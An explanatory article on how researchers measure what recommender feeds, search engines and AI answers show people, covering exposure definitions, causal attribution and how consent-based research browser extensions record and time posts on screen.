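# Measuring what algorithms show people: donated browser data and the problem of attributing effects

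## What researchers want to know, and why they look from the user's browser

Feeds, video sites and search engines use software called recommenders to select items from a large stock and order them for each user. Researchers outside the companies want to know what recommenders show people and what effect that has. The companies rarely tell them, so many use records made on the client side, meaning on the user's own device rather than the platform's servers. They usually collect these records with a browser extension, a small program that volunteers add to their web browser and that can read the pages they visit.

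Two people who open TikTok in their browsers at the same moment see different videos, because TikTok picks the videos in each account's For You feed. TikTok logs both sessions, but nobody outside the company has a record of either. For *What's Political on TikTok?* (2026), Greenfield, Wang and colleagues collected such records between July and September 2023 from 366 American adults, who installed a browser extension, logged in to their own accounts and scrolled through about 40 videos each. Their 15,154 views covered 11,312 different videos. Only 16% of the videos appeared in more than one person's feed, and 63% of the views were of a video that no other participant saw. Some of that variation must come from timing, since the study ran for three months and the available videos change daily. Still, a researcher who opens TikTok on her own computer learns almost nothing about what anyone else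 saw.

Researchers want to know what algorithms show people partly because they suspect recommenders of making tastes more alike, polarising opinion, radicalising users and spreading misinformation. Kohlbrenner, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Rally and WebScience*, argued that research on these suspected effects had stalled because researchers lacked basic information about who saw what, on which platform and when.

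### What a recommender does

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's privacy regulators issue joint guidance, notes in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that platforms may use personal data "to personalise the order or prominence of the content". (The DSA is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and the GDPR is its data protection law.) Most systems base this order on a prediction of what the user will click, watch or buy.

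Much of the data for that prediction comes from past behaviour. Some of this behaviour is deliberate, such as liking a post or following an account. TikTok relies heavily on signals that users give without meaning to, above all how long they watch a video, according to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026). The same article describes tests by computer scientists at Northwestern University, who found that users' attempts to steer the feed away from a subject worked only for a while. The Washington Post used viewing histories shared by TikTok users to estimate how many videos a user has to skip to cancel the effect of watching one to the end. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported the averages as 1.3 for a video about cats or politics and 2.2 for one about mental health. TikTok called the method incomplete.

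A recommender also draws on the accounts a person follows, though platforms differ in how much weight these carry. On TikTok they matter little. Among more than 1,100 volunteers who gave the Post six months of history, only about 10% of the videos came from creators they followed, according to iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025). Finally, a recommender can only pick from what people have posted, so a feed full of war videos during a war may reflect the supply as much as the ranking. What the software shows today also limits what a person can watch today, which in turn influences what it selects tomorrow.

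AI-written answers now appear beside the ranked lists. Google places an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model, on some of its results pages, and people also take their questions straight to chatbots. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*), a category for services that at least a tenth of the EU's population uses each month. AI answers are harder for outside observers to study than links. Anyone can open a linked page later, but the system composes its answer on the spot, so researchers can't go back to it unless somebody saves the text.

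### Four vantage points

Researchers can look at all this through the platform's own logs, through surveys, through automated accounts, or through data that users donate.

A platform's logs are the best record of what it sent to each user, and the platform can also change the ranking for some users but not others. In August 2026, Bloomberg showed how much a company can learn this way when it reported on a confidential TikTok review of the account of a 16-year-old who had died in 2022. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) recounts that the reviewers could count more than 7,500 videos the boy had viewed in two weeks and sort them by theme. They also noted that he was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok had withheld a change meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. TikTok thus had both the record and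 the comparison, which outsiders learned of from the press more than four years later.

Researchers' access to platform data has become worse in some respects. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how X, formerly Twitter, ended its free academic access in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later. By contrast, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act obliges the largest platforms and search engines to give researchers data. Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS considers this arrangement helpful but imperfect, according to Bruns's conference notes, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (Executive Digest, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its obligations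 and gave the company six months to carry it out. Even when access is generous, the company still decides how to collect and sample the data, and researchers often cannot check either. The access also covers only one platform at a time, while people use several.

An automated account is one that a program runs from a script to record what the platform recommends. It needs no volunteers, and the researcher controls everything about the supposed user, so two accounts can differ in a single respect. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms' algorithms, used this method around the 2025 NATO summit in The Hague. Its staff set up accounts that imitated Dutch TikTok users, trained them on neutral queries about NATO, and compared the For You feed with the search results. Military hardware and weapons featured in about 40% of the feed's videos and speculation about war in 19%,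 while the search results leaned towards views on NATO itself. This is good evidence that TikTok's feed and search treat the same interest differently, but weak evidence of what Dutch people saw, because no real user behaves like the script. *Computational observation* (Haim and Nienierza, 2019) identifies this as the main drawback of simulated profiles, since the control that makes them reliable also makes them artificial.

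Surveys, by contrast, let researchers question large and varied groups about any platform or device, and they are the obvious way to find out what people thought of what they saw. But respondents can report only what they noticed, and they may not understand a word such as "politics" in the way the researcher meant it. When several of Greenfield's participants had seen the same video, they disagreed on whether it was political in 22% of cases.

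People are poor judges even of how much they use a platform. Griffiths, Halliwell and colleagues (2026), in *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use*, asked 103 TikTok users how often they had used the app in the past month, then counted the videos in the data files that the participants had requested from TikTok. Of two people who both answered "sometimes", one had received 99 videos and the other 19,526. The sample was small and consisted mostly of young women. People who reported more use did tend to have received more videos (the rank correlation was 0.55, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both measures put people in the same order). But a scale on which one answer covers a roughly 200-fold range is close to useless for measuring the size of a person's exposure.

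Older work had similar results. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies that had both self-reports and logs of digital media use, and found an average correlation of 0.38 between the two. Squaring that gives 0.14, so the self-reports account for about a seventh of the variation in the logs.

People's errors in reporting their own use run in both directions, which makes them harder to correct than a steady bias. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), about 60% of TikTok users estimated their time roughly in line with the log, and nearly all the others overestimated it. Zoltán Kmetty and Ádám Stefkovics compared survey answers with donated data from 755 Hungarian Facebook users and found that people under-reported the things they did most often, such as commenting and reacting,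 according to RECENS's *New publication by Zoltán Kmetty and Ádám Stefkovics* (2026).

Errors in self-reported screen time can cancel out in an average and still make comparisons between individuals unreliable. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2025) followed 495 American adolescents whose phones logged their app use for three weeks. Mean daily screen time was 4.9 hours in the logs and 4.7 hours in the self-reports, but the correlation between an individual's self-report and log was only 0.45, and only 0.18 when the question covered the past year. The logs also missed activity on other devices. The adolescents reported about two and a half hours of gaming a day and their phones recorded half an hour, but they said only a third of their gaming took place on a phone, so not all of the difference was reporting error.

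Data donation, a person's informed decision to give researchers records of their own online activity, lets researchers study real users without relying on their memory. Some donors hand over an account archive, the copy of stored data that a platform supplies on request. The archive contains only what the company chose to include; TikTok's lists the videos but omits how long the person watched. Others install a browser extension, which needs no cooperation from the platform because it reads the page as the browser displays it, including the comments and like counts around an item. In a one-month pilot, Kohlbrenner and colleagues recorded 4,466,200 page visits by 1,817 volunteers. *GESIS Surf* (Ramirez, Mangold and Stier, 2026) describes the newest tool of this sort, which has run with more than 1,000 participants. It can save a copy of each page at the moment of the visit, which matters because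 a researcher who fetches the same address a week later may get a different page.

Donated data have limits that better software cannot remove. An extension covers only the browser in which a volunteer installed it, so it misses what they see in phone apps. *The CAST-framework*, a 2026 guide to measuring social media use, notes that a log records a like but not what the person meant by it. Donors may also differ from the people who decline, and *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) argues that donation therefore changes where error enters the data without eliminating it. Finally, the data include only what reached the screen, not the thousands of items the recommender passed over, which stay on the platform's servers.

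### What people saw, and what caused it

Before the 2024 US presidential election, researchers at the project Cybersecurity for Democracy found in TikTok viewing data that men were 12.5% more likely than women to see videos about Donald Trump. Damon McCoy, the project's co-director, asked in NYU's *What's in your TikTok feed?* how much of this the algorithm had caused and how much came from what people wanted to watch. Coverage of such findings often fails to separate what people saw from what caused it. The 12.5% figure measures what people saw, but it doesn't show whether TikTok's software treats men differently or whether men linger on different videos.

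A *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same person under a different condition. For a man who saw twenty Trump videos last week, it might be the feed he would have had that week if TikTok had listed the newest posts from accounts he follows. Researchers can't observe that feed, because he lived through the week only once, so to study causes they have to compare him with somebody else, or with himself at another time.

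Confounding and selection can both make comparisons misleading. *Confounding* means that another factor influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. A keen interest in politics, for example, may lead people both to watch more political videos and to hold firmer opinions. Heavy viewers would then have firmer opinions even if the videos changed nobody's mind. *Selection* means that how people enter the data is related to what the researchers are studying. When German newsrooms and research institutes asked TikTok users for their histories, 681 people responded, and around 80% of them voted for the Greens or the Left Party, as the Stuttgarter Zeitung acknowledged. An average over their feeds could badly misstate how much right-wing content reaches German users in general.

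In a *randomised experiment*, chance decides who gets which condition. If researchers randomly give half of 2,000 volunteers a feed in date order and leave the other half with their usual one, the two groups differ at the start only by chance. Any later difference too large to be chance must come from the change of feed. Randomising removes confounding but not selection, since all 2,000 people volunteered.

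Without such a comparison, Greenfield and colleagues' results have several possible explanations. Participants who were more interested in politics marked a larger share of their feeds as political. TikTok may have inferred their interest and shown them more political videos, or they may have searched for such videos and followed the people who make them. They may also have had much the same feed as everyone else and been quicker to call a video political.

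## What counts as exposure

Before researchers can ask why a post reached someone, they have to decide whether it did. Studies and platforms use "exposure" for several different events, from a server sending a post to a person stopping to read it, and the number of exposures they count depends heavily on which event they pick.

### From available to acted on

An item in a feed can pass through six steps:

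1. Potential exposure: the platform could show the item to this person, for example because an account she follows posted it.
2. Sent: the platform's servers send the item to her browser.
3. Drawn: the browser adds the item to the page, perhaps far below the part she is looking at.
4. In the viewport: the item enters the part of the page visible in her browser window.
5. Attended to: she looks at it and takes something in.
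6. Acted on: she clicks, likes, shares or does something else that leaves a trace.

In an invented example, Maria opens a feed that contains only posts from accounts she follows. Those accounts have posted 400 times since her last visit, including 60 posts about politics. The site sends her browser 60 posts in two batches. The browser draws 40 of them before she stops, and 25 enter the viewport. She reads nine, likes one and opens a link in another.

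| Step | Posts | About politics | Political share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential exposure | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| Sent | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| Drawn | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| In the viewport | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Attended to | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| Acted on | 2 | 1 | 50% |

The political share of Maria's feed was 15%, 40% or 50%, depending on which step is counted as exposure. She acted on 8% of the posts that appeared on her screen and 0.5% of the posts she could have seen.

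The recommender made the cut from 400 to 60, and Maria made most of the later cuts by scrolling and then stopping. Her scrolling also affected the first cut, because feeds load in batches. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, typically requests 10 or 30 posts at a time, according to *Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of a feed that recommends academic papers there. If Maria had stopped sooner, the site would not have sent the second batch. *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015), a post by the company's researchers, likewise reports that what people see depends on both ranking and the time they spend scrolling. Even a perfect record of the screen therefore partly reflects the user's own choices.

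Attention is the hardest step to observe. Two advertising standards bodies, the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB) and the Media Rating Council (MRC), have tried to standardise how companies measure it. According to TV Technology's *IAB and MRC Release Attention Measurement Guidelines for Public Comment* (2025), their draft listed four approaches: data signals, visual tracking, physiological and neurological observation, and panels or surveys. They published the final version, *Attention Measurement Guidelines*, in November 2025. A browser extension by itself can supply only data signals, such as how long a post stayed in view.

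Studies that report "exposure" may have measured any of the earlier steps. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compared posts with identical text by different authors in Bluesky's custom feeds, and scored exposure by whether and where a feed returned each copy. When the copies were posted within 30 minutes of each other, one by a newcomer to the feed was 27 percentage points less likely to be returned at all. This is a good measure of how a feed treats authors, but it does not show whether anyone scrolled far enough to see the post. The news organisation The Markup counted at a similar step for *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021). Its software opened Facebook as a panel member would and saved the top 40 or so posts, however far that person usually scrolled.

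Other researchers have no record of viewing and must infer it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates how many tweets a user saw in one period as *a* × (the user's retweets in the previous period) + *b*, rounded to a whole number. The researchers choose *a* and *b* to make their model fit the data. With invented values of 30 for *a* and 200 for *b*, someone who retweeted five times would have seen 350 tweets, and someone who never retweeted would have seen 200. The formula gives the same number to any two people who retweet nothing, even if one reads for hours and the other barely logs on.

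### The Facebook and Google definitions

The best-known definition comes from Facebook's own staff. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, used the company's logs to follow links to political and other serious news among 10.1 million American users over six months. They counted a potential exposure when a user's friend shared such a link, an exposure when the link "appears on screen" in the user's News Feed, and a selection when the user clicked. Of 3.8 billion potential exposures, 903 million (about 24%) became exposures, and 59 million of those (about 6.5%) led to clicks. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023) made the same three-stage comparison for 208 million American users.

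The phrase "on screen" sets no minimum time, so the definition counts a headline that someone scrolled past the same as one they read. Bakshy and colleagues concede that their line between exposure and consumption is imperfect, because people may read an article's summary in the feed without clicking.

Their definition also covers only links, which matters more now than in 2015. In the second quarter of 2026, 98.9% of views in the American Facebook feed were of posts with no link to an outside site, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026).

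Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, adapted the idea to search, using volunteers' browsers instead of company logs. They define exposure as the content that appears on a user's screen, including links, text and media, but they measured only the links. Their extension saved the code of the first page of Google results, and a program extracted the web addresses. The measure counts a link at the bottom of the page whether or not the person scrolled down to it, so in Maria's terms it records what the browser drew.

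The same researchers define engagement as anything a person does in the browser, such as clicking a link, typing an address or switching tabs. A follow is engagement given exposure, meaning that the person sees the results and visits an address within the next minute. The one-minute limit is a convention. It excludes a click made after 90 seconds of studying the results, but includes a visit to an unrelated address typed 20 seconds after the search. Earlier studies used other limits, such as 30 seconds and no more than three page visits.

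The Bluesky data suggest that such a limit can make a large difference. *Paper Skygest* recorded 161,669 likes, but only 8,637, about 5%, came within 60 seconds of the user opening the feed. Some of the others probably came from people who found the post by another route, and some from people who took longer to read.

The Google study's measure of engagement also covers much more than the last row of Maria's table. In 2020 the extension recorded 212,796 follows from Google results by 459 people, and 31.2 million visits to web addresses of any kind by 688 people. Most of those visits did not begin with a search. The study's main comparison found that people's choices were more partisan than their search results, but those choices include many visits that Google had no part in.

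Robertson and colleagues name two common substitutes for a record of what appeared on people's screens. "Hypothetical exposure" is what a simulated user receives, and "selected exposure" is what researchers reconstruct from clicks. Selected exposure includes only items that people chose, so it leaves out what they saw and ignored.

### Potential exposure from donated lists

Outsiders can estimate potential exposure by asking people which accounts they follow. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, by Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), 1,115 Americans donated lists of the pages and groups they followed, 251,220 in total. The researchers took a random 10% of these because CrowdTangle, the Meta tool that supplied the posts, limited each dashboard to 25,000 pages or groups. About 17,000 of the sampled pages and groups had published posts, 193 million in total between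 January 2012 and July 2023. After weighting the participants to resemble the population, the researchers classed about 18% of potential exposure as political.

Such data are good evidence of what people signed up for. For instance, political posts made up 25% of potential exposure among people aged 65 and over and 12% among those aged 18 to 24. The data also go back a decade, whereas an extension can record screens only from the day a volunteer installs it. They also supply part of the pool of posts that researchers could compare with a recorded feed, if they had one for the same people.

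The lists are a weak stand-in for the feed. They exclude friends' posts, private groups and recommendations from accounts the person does not follow. Zaman and colleagues acknowledge this, but defend the lists by citing Meta's reports, in which followed sources supplied 30–40% of feed views in 2021 and 2022. Meta puts the share at 29.4% for the second quarter of 2026, with 14.6% from groups users had joined and 14.8% from pages they followed. Friends supplied 20.2% and unconnected accounts 36.6%. Even within that 29.4%, the recommender selects which posts appear, so a page that publishes 50 times a day can dominate someone's potential exposure yet hardly appear in their feed.

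The paper also describes no adjustment for when each person started following a page, so a post from 2014 may count as exposure for someone who started following it in 2022.

Zaman and colleagues sometimes overlook the difference between what pages publish and what users see in their feeds. They describe the 18% as a share of what is "in an average user's feed", which their data cannot show. The same problem affects their estimates of the effects of Facebook's ranking changes. In the first year after a January 2018 update that favoured posts likely to start conversations, the political share was 15.5% above their model's forecast, while the number of political posts barely changed. They conclude that Facebook had filtered non-political posts out of people's feeds. But their data contain whatever the pages published, whether or not Facebook showed it to anyone, so a ranking change can affect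 the data only by changing what pages publish. The result is at least as consistent with pages posting less non-political material.

### How long and how much

Companies that log views have to decide how much of an item must be visible, and for how long. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes how Twitter's software logged a "linger impression" when enough of a tweet stayed visible for long enough, even during scrolling. The paper contrasts this with a "render impression", which software logs whenever it draws or fetches the tweet. The researchers could not try another minimum, because Twitter had written this one into its apps. Meta publishes its rule in a guide to its *Widely Viewed Content Report*. Advertising has had a shared rule since MRC's *Viewable Ad Impression Measurement Guidelines* (2014), and IAB's *Anatomy of a Video Impression* (2024) repeats the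 part on video. In March 2025, YouTube dropped the minimum watch time for its short videos and kept the old count under the name "engaged views".

| Rule | What must be visible | Minimum time | If the same item returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Facebook feed | Item covers half the screen | 0.25 seconds | Another view, same viewer |
| Twitter, 2021 | Half the tweet | 0.5 seconds | Another impression |
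| MRC, online ads | Half the ad, in the active tab | 1 second, or 2 for video | Counts once per session |
| YouTube Shorts since March 2025 | Video starts to play | None | Replays count |

The rules differ in the area they require as well as the time. Twitter required half of the tweet to be visible, while Meta requires the post to cover half of the screen. Read literally, Meta's rule would never count a two-line post on a large monitor. MRC claims only that its own rule establishes an "opportunity to see".

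The minimum viewing time that counts as exposure matters because many views are short. In *Identification, Impacts, and Opportunities of Three Common Measurement Considerations*, Muise, Ram and colleagues (2023) analysed screenshots taken every five seconds from the phones of 115 Americans for two weeks in 2019 and 2020. Almost half of the stretches of political content lasted five seconds, the shortest the method could detect. The longest, an episode of the *Joe Rogan Experience*, ran for just under half an hour. Stretches of ten seconds or less made up 63% of the total number but 17% of the total time.

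Counting stretches of viewing therefore mostly measures glances, while adding up the minutes mostly measures long sessions. Muise and colleagues consider both practices risky. They call the first "flattening", because it gives a glance and a half-hour programme the same weight, and the second "bundling", because it treats many glances as equal to one long viewing. They cite an advertising experiment in which under 20% of people remembered an ad after ten seconds of exposure, compared with 97% after four minutes. They advise keeping the durations and choosing a cut-off that suits the effect being studied.

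### Five hard cases

A post that someone scrolls past in a fifth of a second is too brief to count as a view under the standards of Meta, Twitter or the MRC. A copy of the page's code would include it like any other post. Screenshots taken every five seconds would have a 4% chance of catching it, and would then record it as a five-second view. According to Cynopsis' *MRC Finalizes Mobile Viewability Guidelines*, the MRC kept its one-second minimum on phones but added a separate figure, Sub-Second Impressions, for display ads in newsfeeds. Researchers could also report very short views separately, since a fifth of a second may be enough to recognise a face, though it is too short to follow an argument.

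Suppose a person starts a political talk show on YouTube and switches to another tab to answer email. Her browser history contains a visit to the video, and the Google study's 2020 extension, which logged changes of the active tab, would show that she left it. The exposure would end under the MRC's rule, because the tab is no longer in focus, and under any on-screen definition. Yet she still hears every word, and the words are most of a talk show's content. The MRC did not require sound in 2014 because measurers often could not detect it. A study of talk shows or music also needs to measure what was audible and should report it separately.

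If the same post appears to one person three times, Meta counts three views and one viewer, and the MRC counts one impression if all three fall within a session. The Markup counted a post again whenever a later capture contained it. *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (2022) counted several views by one reader as one. Researchers should count the person once when measuring how many people a rumour reached, but they should count all three views and record the time of each when testing whether repetition makes a rumour more believable. It also matters whether the person scrolled back to the post or the recommender showed it again, which a count alone doesn't show.

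Exposure is harder to measure in AI Overviews. If an Overview paraphrases a health site and cites it with a small link, Robertson and colleagues' broad definition counts both the text and the link as exposure, but their working measure counts only one web address, as it would for an ordinary result. If the Overview uses the site's claim without linking to it, the measure records nothing. The user may also never follow a link to the site, because the paraphrase has already answered her question.

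Reading a summary that cites a site should not count as exposure to the site itself, because the summary may have softened the site's claim or cited the site to correct it. Researchers should separately record the text of the summary, the sources it names or links to, and any visits to those sources.

A chatbot's reply does not exist until someone types a question, so the person acts before the exposure, which reverses the usual order. Search also begins with a question, but the pages Google lists were already on the web. For a feed, one can at least imagine the full list of posts it might have shown. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to potential exposure is the range of replies the system would have given to the same question on another attempt, or after a different earlier conversation. Researchers can sample that range by asking again, but they can't list every reply in it.

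The later steps still make sense for chatbot replies. A long reply may run over several screens, so it matters which part was in the viewport, and clicking a cited link or asking a further question is engagement given exposure. But counting how many people saw the same item no longer works. Few of the TikTok videos in Greenfield and colleagues' data reached more than one participant, and almost no chatbot reply of any length would. Researchers have to compare the claims or cited sources in the replies instead.

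### Why position matters

People attend more to items near the top of a feed, so two people shown the same links in different orders may well read different ones. In the 2015 Facebook study, the lower a link was in the feed, the lower its click rate. *Paper Skygest* found the same strong pattern for likes and reposts on Bluesky in data up to September 2025. Such patterns overstate the effect of position if the recommender has already put the most appealing posts first. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) separates the effect of position from that of appeal with an experiment that rotated the order of posts from Reddit's popular page, so that different participants saw the same post in different positions. In one order, for instance, the tenth post moved to the top and the others shifted down one place.

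Studies that lack a record of attention can account for position with a rank-weighted average, which gives higher results more weight. Robertson and colleagues used one to summarise how partisan the news on a search results page was. Each news site's score ranged from −1, if only Democrats in a large panel of Twitter users had shared its links, to 1, if only Republicans had. For each rank, the researchers calculated the mean of all the scores from the top of the page to that point. They then averaged these running means to get the page's score.

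If page A has three results with scores of 0.6, 0 and 0, and page B has three with scores of 0, 0 and 0.6, the plain mean is 0.2 for both.

| | Running mean at rank 1 | At rank 2 | At rank 3 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page A (0.6, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 ÷ 3 = 0.367 |
| Page B (0, 0, 0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 ÷ 3 = 0.067 |

Page A scores five and a half times as high as page B because its Republican-leaning site comes first. The first site's score is included in all three running means, while the last site's score is included in only one. The resulting weights are 61%, 28% and 11% for the three positions. On a page of ten results, the first carries 29% of the weight and the last 1%.

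Rank-based weights are based on an assumption about how attention falls off with rank, and nobody measured them on the participants' own screens. They stay the same whether a person read only the first result or all ten. Rank also does not always match height on the page. When an AI Overview takes up the top of the screen, the first link below it still has rank one, although the user may have to scroll to see it. If an extension recorded how long each result stayed in the viewport, researchers could weight results by time in view instead.

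## How a browser extension records a page

One of the 25 posts that appeared on Maria's screen was about a bus strike. If she had volunteered for a study, the researchers' extension would have copied the post, timed how long it stayed in view and sent a record to a university server. The post could have been lost at any of these steps, usually without an error message.

### Installation

Most research extensions have the same main parts. *Social-Annotate* (Najafi, Uluturk and Varol, 2026) describes them for a tool that collects and labels social media posts. A manifest lists the extension's components and the permissions it needs. Background scripts run separately from any web page and handle jobs such as contacting a server. Content scripts run inside the pages a person visits, where they can read and change the page's content.

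During installation, the browser lists the permissions the extension requests, and the volunteer has to accept them. The extension that Haim and Nienierza tested in 2018 requested access only to Facebook. GESIS Surf runs on every site a participant visits, so it needs much broader access, but it records nothing until the participant has given informed consent and logged in. Someone else may still use the same computer. Haim and Nienierza's extension handled this by storing a scrambled version of the participant's Facebook identifier and ignoring anyone else who logged in.

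### Two ways to copy a post

When Maria opens her feed, the site's program requests a batch of posts, and the platform's server returns them as structured data, with labelled fields such as author, text and time. The program converts the data into HTML, the markup that describes a page's contents, and the browser draws the page. An extension can copy the bus strike post before or after this conversion.

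In HTML capture, a content script reads the finished page. It can save the whole page, as GESIS Surf does, or extract only the posts with selectors, which are patterns that match elements in the page's markup. *FakeZero* (2025), which presents an extension that flags misinformation, gives the selector for a post on X as `article[data-testid="tweet"]`, which matches any "article" element that X's programmers have labelled "tweet". Feeds add posts as people scroll, so a single copy made when the page loads would miss much of a long visit. Haim and Nienierza's extension therefore reapplied its selectors each time the person scrolled.

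In network capture, the extension copies the server's response before the page displays it. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an extension that did this on X. It intercepted the requests that fetch new posts, paused the page's program, sent the response to the researchers' server and then let the program continue with an edited version. Researchers who only want a record can pass the response on unchanged. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues published open-source code for the technique in *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024). Zeeschuimer, a Firefox extension included in the University of Helsinki's list of research tools, *Other social media*, also collects data from a site's traffic while a person browses.

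Network capture would have recorded the 60 posts the server sent during Maria's visit, and HTML capture would have recorded at most the 40 the browser drew. Neither method alone would have shown that only 25 entered the viewport. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), which used network capture with automated accounts, states that its software saved everything the platforms sent to the browser, displayed or not. HTML capture can also record many posts that never appear on the screen. Haim and Nienierza recorded 6,809 visits to Facebook's main feed, and in 48% of them the person did not scroll, so the data included any posts further down the page that the person never reached.

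A network response can include fields that the page never displays, such as an internal identifier or an exact time. It includes the recommender's score for a post only if the platform sends that score to the browser. Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't easily access the posts that the recommender didn't select.

Either method can record the ads in a feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension that reordered the feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit users but left the ads in their original places, so the ads must have been recognisable in the responses. Ads can be harder to recognise in HTML. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that social media sites usually obfuscate their code, and that many of the protections seem designed to defeat ad blockers. On news sites, an advertiser's server often loads the ad into a separate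 frame, so a plain copy of the page's HTML contains the frame but not the ad.

HTML capture is better than network capture at recording what other software did to the page. If Maria had an ad blocker that hid an ad after it arrived, a network record would still list the ad as delivered.

| | HTML capture | Network capture |
|---|---|---|
| Items sent but not drawn | Missed | Recorded |
| Items drawn but never in view | Recorded | Recorded |
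| Fields the page does not display | Mostly missed | Recorded if the platform sends them |
| Ads in a feed | Recorded, though hard to label | Recorded if they arrive with the posts |
| Changes made by other extensions | Recorded | Missed |
| Usual cause of failure | The site changes its markup | The site changes the request's address or the data's format |

### Detecting what entered the viewport

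To find out which posts Maria could see, the extension needs a content script that follows each post's position. Browsers have two built-in functions for this, and FakeZero uses both. MutationObserver reports when a page gains new elements, and IntersectionObserver reports when an element enters or leaves the viewport. A script that times each post might work like this:

```
on new element matching POST_SELECTOR:
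    watch(element)                        # IntersectionObserver

on watched element crossing 50% visible:
    if at least 50% is now visible: start(element)
    else: stop(element)

on tab hidden, window unfocused, user idle or page closed:
    for each element with a running clock: stop(element)

on user returning to this tab:
    for each element at least 50% visible: start(element)

start(element):
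    began[element] = now

stop(element):
    if element in began:
        save(post_id(element), began[element], now - began[element])
        delete began[element]
```

This version saves each appearance of a post separately, with its starting time and duration, and sets no minimum time. Researchers can later apply Meta's quarter of a second or the MRC's one second, and can choose whether to count a post once or each time it returns to the screen. The 50% limit is harder to change afterwards because the script doesn't record smaller fractions. It also excludes any post more than twice as tall as the window, since half of it can never be visible at once. To capture these posts, a second rule could start timing when a post fills half the window.

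FakeZero also tries to expand posts cut short by a "See more" link before it reads them. That suits a misinformation detector, which needs the full text, but in a study of exposure it would record text that the person never opened.

GESIS Surf records the scroll position at most once per second and doesn't time each post. A post that someone scrolls past in a fifth of a second can therefore fall between two readings. Researchers also need each post's height to work out which posts were on the screen. The HTML alone doesn't give that, because a post's height depends on the width of the window and the size of the text.

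### From the browser to the dataset

Before upload, the extension can discard or mask data on Maria's computer. GESIS Surf checks each site against a list of rules. For an email service or a bank, it sends the site's name but not the page title or HTML. For a pornography site, it also hides the name, though it still records where on the page the person clicked and how far they scrolled. It records sites with no rule in full, so the protection depends on how complete the list is.

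Other projects filter by content. Haim and Nienierza's extension kept only posts that Facebook marked as public, to protect the participants' friends. Kohlbrenner and colleagues' WebScience toolkit lets researchers run a classifier inside the browser. In one study, the extension analysed the text of a news article on the participant's computer and sent only a yes-or-no result, without the address, title or text.

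Classifying text on the volunteer's computer protects privacy well, but if the classifier was wrong, researchers can't run a better one on text they never collected. Researchers who collect complete pages can correct their analysis years later, but they have to store far more private material.

GESIS Surf keeps its records in a small database in the browser and uploads each one when the person closes the page, tab or window it describes. Each record has an identifier that links an event to a visit, a tab, a window and a browsing session. If the record for any of these four is missing from the database, the extension discards the event and logs an error.

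A program on the server parses the upload, extracting the fields the researchers need. For Maria's post, the final row might contain her participant code, the time, the site, the post's identifier and text, its position (seventh), its time in view (6.2 seconds) and whether she liked it. Most of this extraction happens on the server when the extension uploads full HTML. Re-downloading the pages is a poor substitute for recording them. In *Beyond time delays* (2025), Ulloa, Mangold and colleagues found that even an almost immediate attempt missed at least 33.8% of the news content that people had seen.

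### Measuring time and attention

Researchers often want to know how long someone spent on a whole site as well as on each post, but browser histories are poor evidence of this. A common shortcut is to assume that a person read each page until the next one loaded. Kohlbrenner and colleagues give the example of someone who reads page A for 30 seconds, opens page B in a new tab and reads it for 17 seconds, then returns to page A for 45 seconds before following a link to page C. The shortcut gives 30 seconds for A and 62 for B, but the correct figures are 75 and 17.

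WebScience counts attention time only while a page is in the selected tab of the selected window, and it pauses when a lack of mouse and keyboard activity suggests that the person has left. In their one-month pilot, Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared attention time with three simpler measures. The time until the next page load differed from it by at least 25% on 36.7% of visits. Dwell time, from the opening of a page to its closing, differed by that much on 38.2% of visits, and dwell time minus any period when the page was hidden or unfocused did so on 21.1%. The first two measures differed more from attention time for younger participants, probably because they keep more tabs open. A study that used either measure to compare age groups could therefore mistake a difference in tab habits for a difference in attention.

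These figures measure disagreement with WebScience, which is an imperfect standard. For example, it may treat someone who watches a long video without touching the mouse as having left.

Stray and colleagues measured time differently in a study of 9,386 American desktop users between September 2024 and February 2025. Once a minute, their extension recorded whether Facebook, X or Reddit was the active page. It also recorded each time a post or comment newly appeared in the browser window. They combined the two signals to estimate how long each person actively used each site per day.

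The signals compensate for each other's weaknesses. A once-a-minute check alone would count a feed left open during lunch as viewing time, but the item records would show that nothing new had appeared on the screen. Item records alone would not show how long a person looked at the last post.

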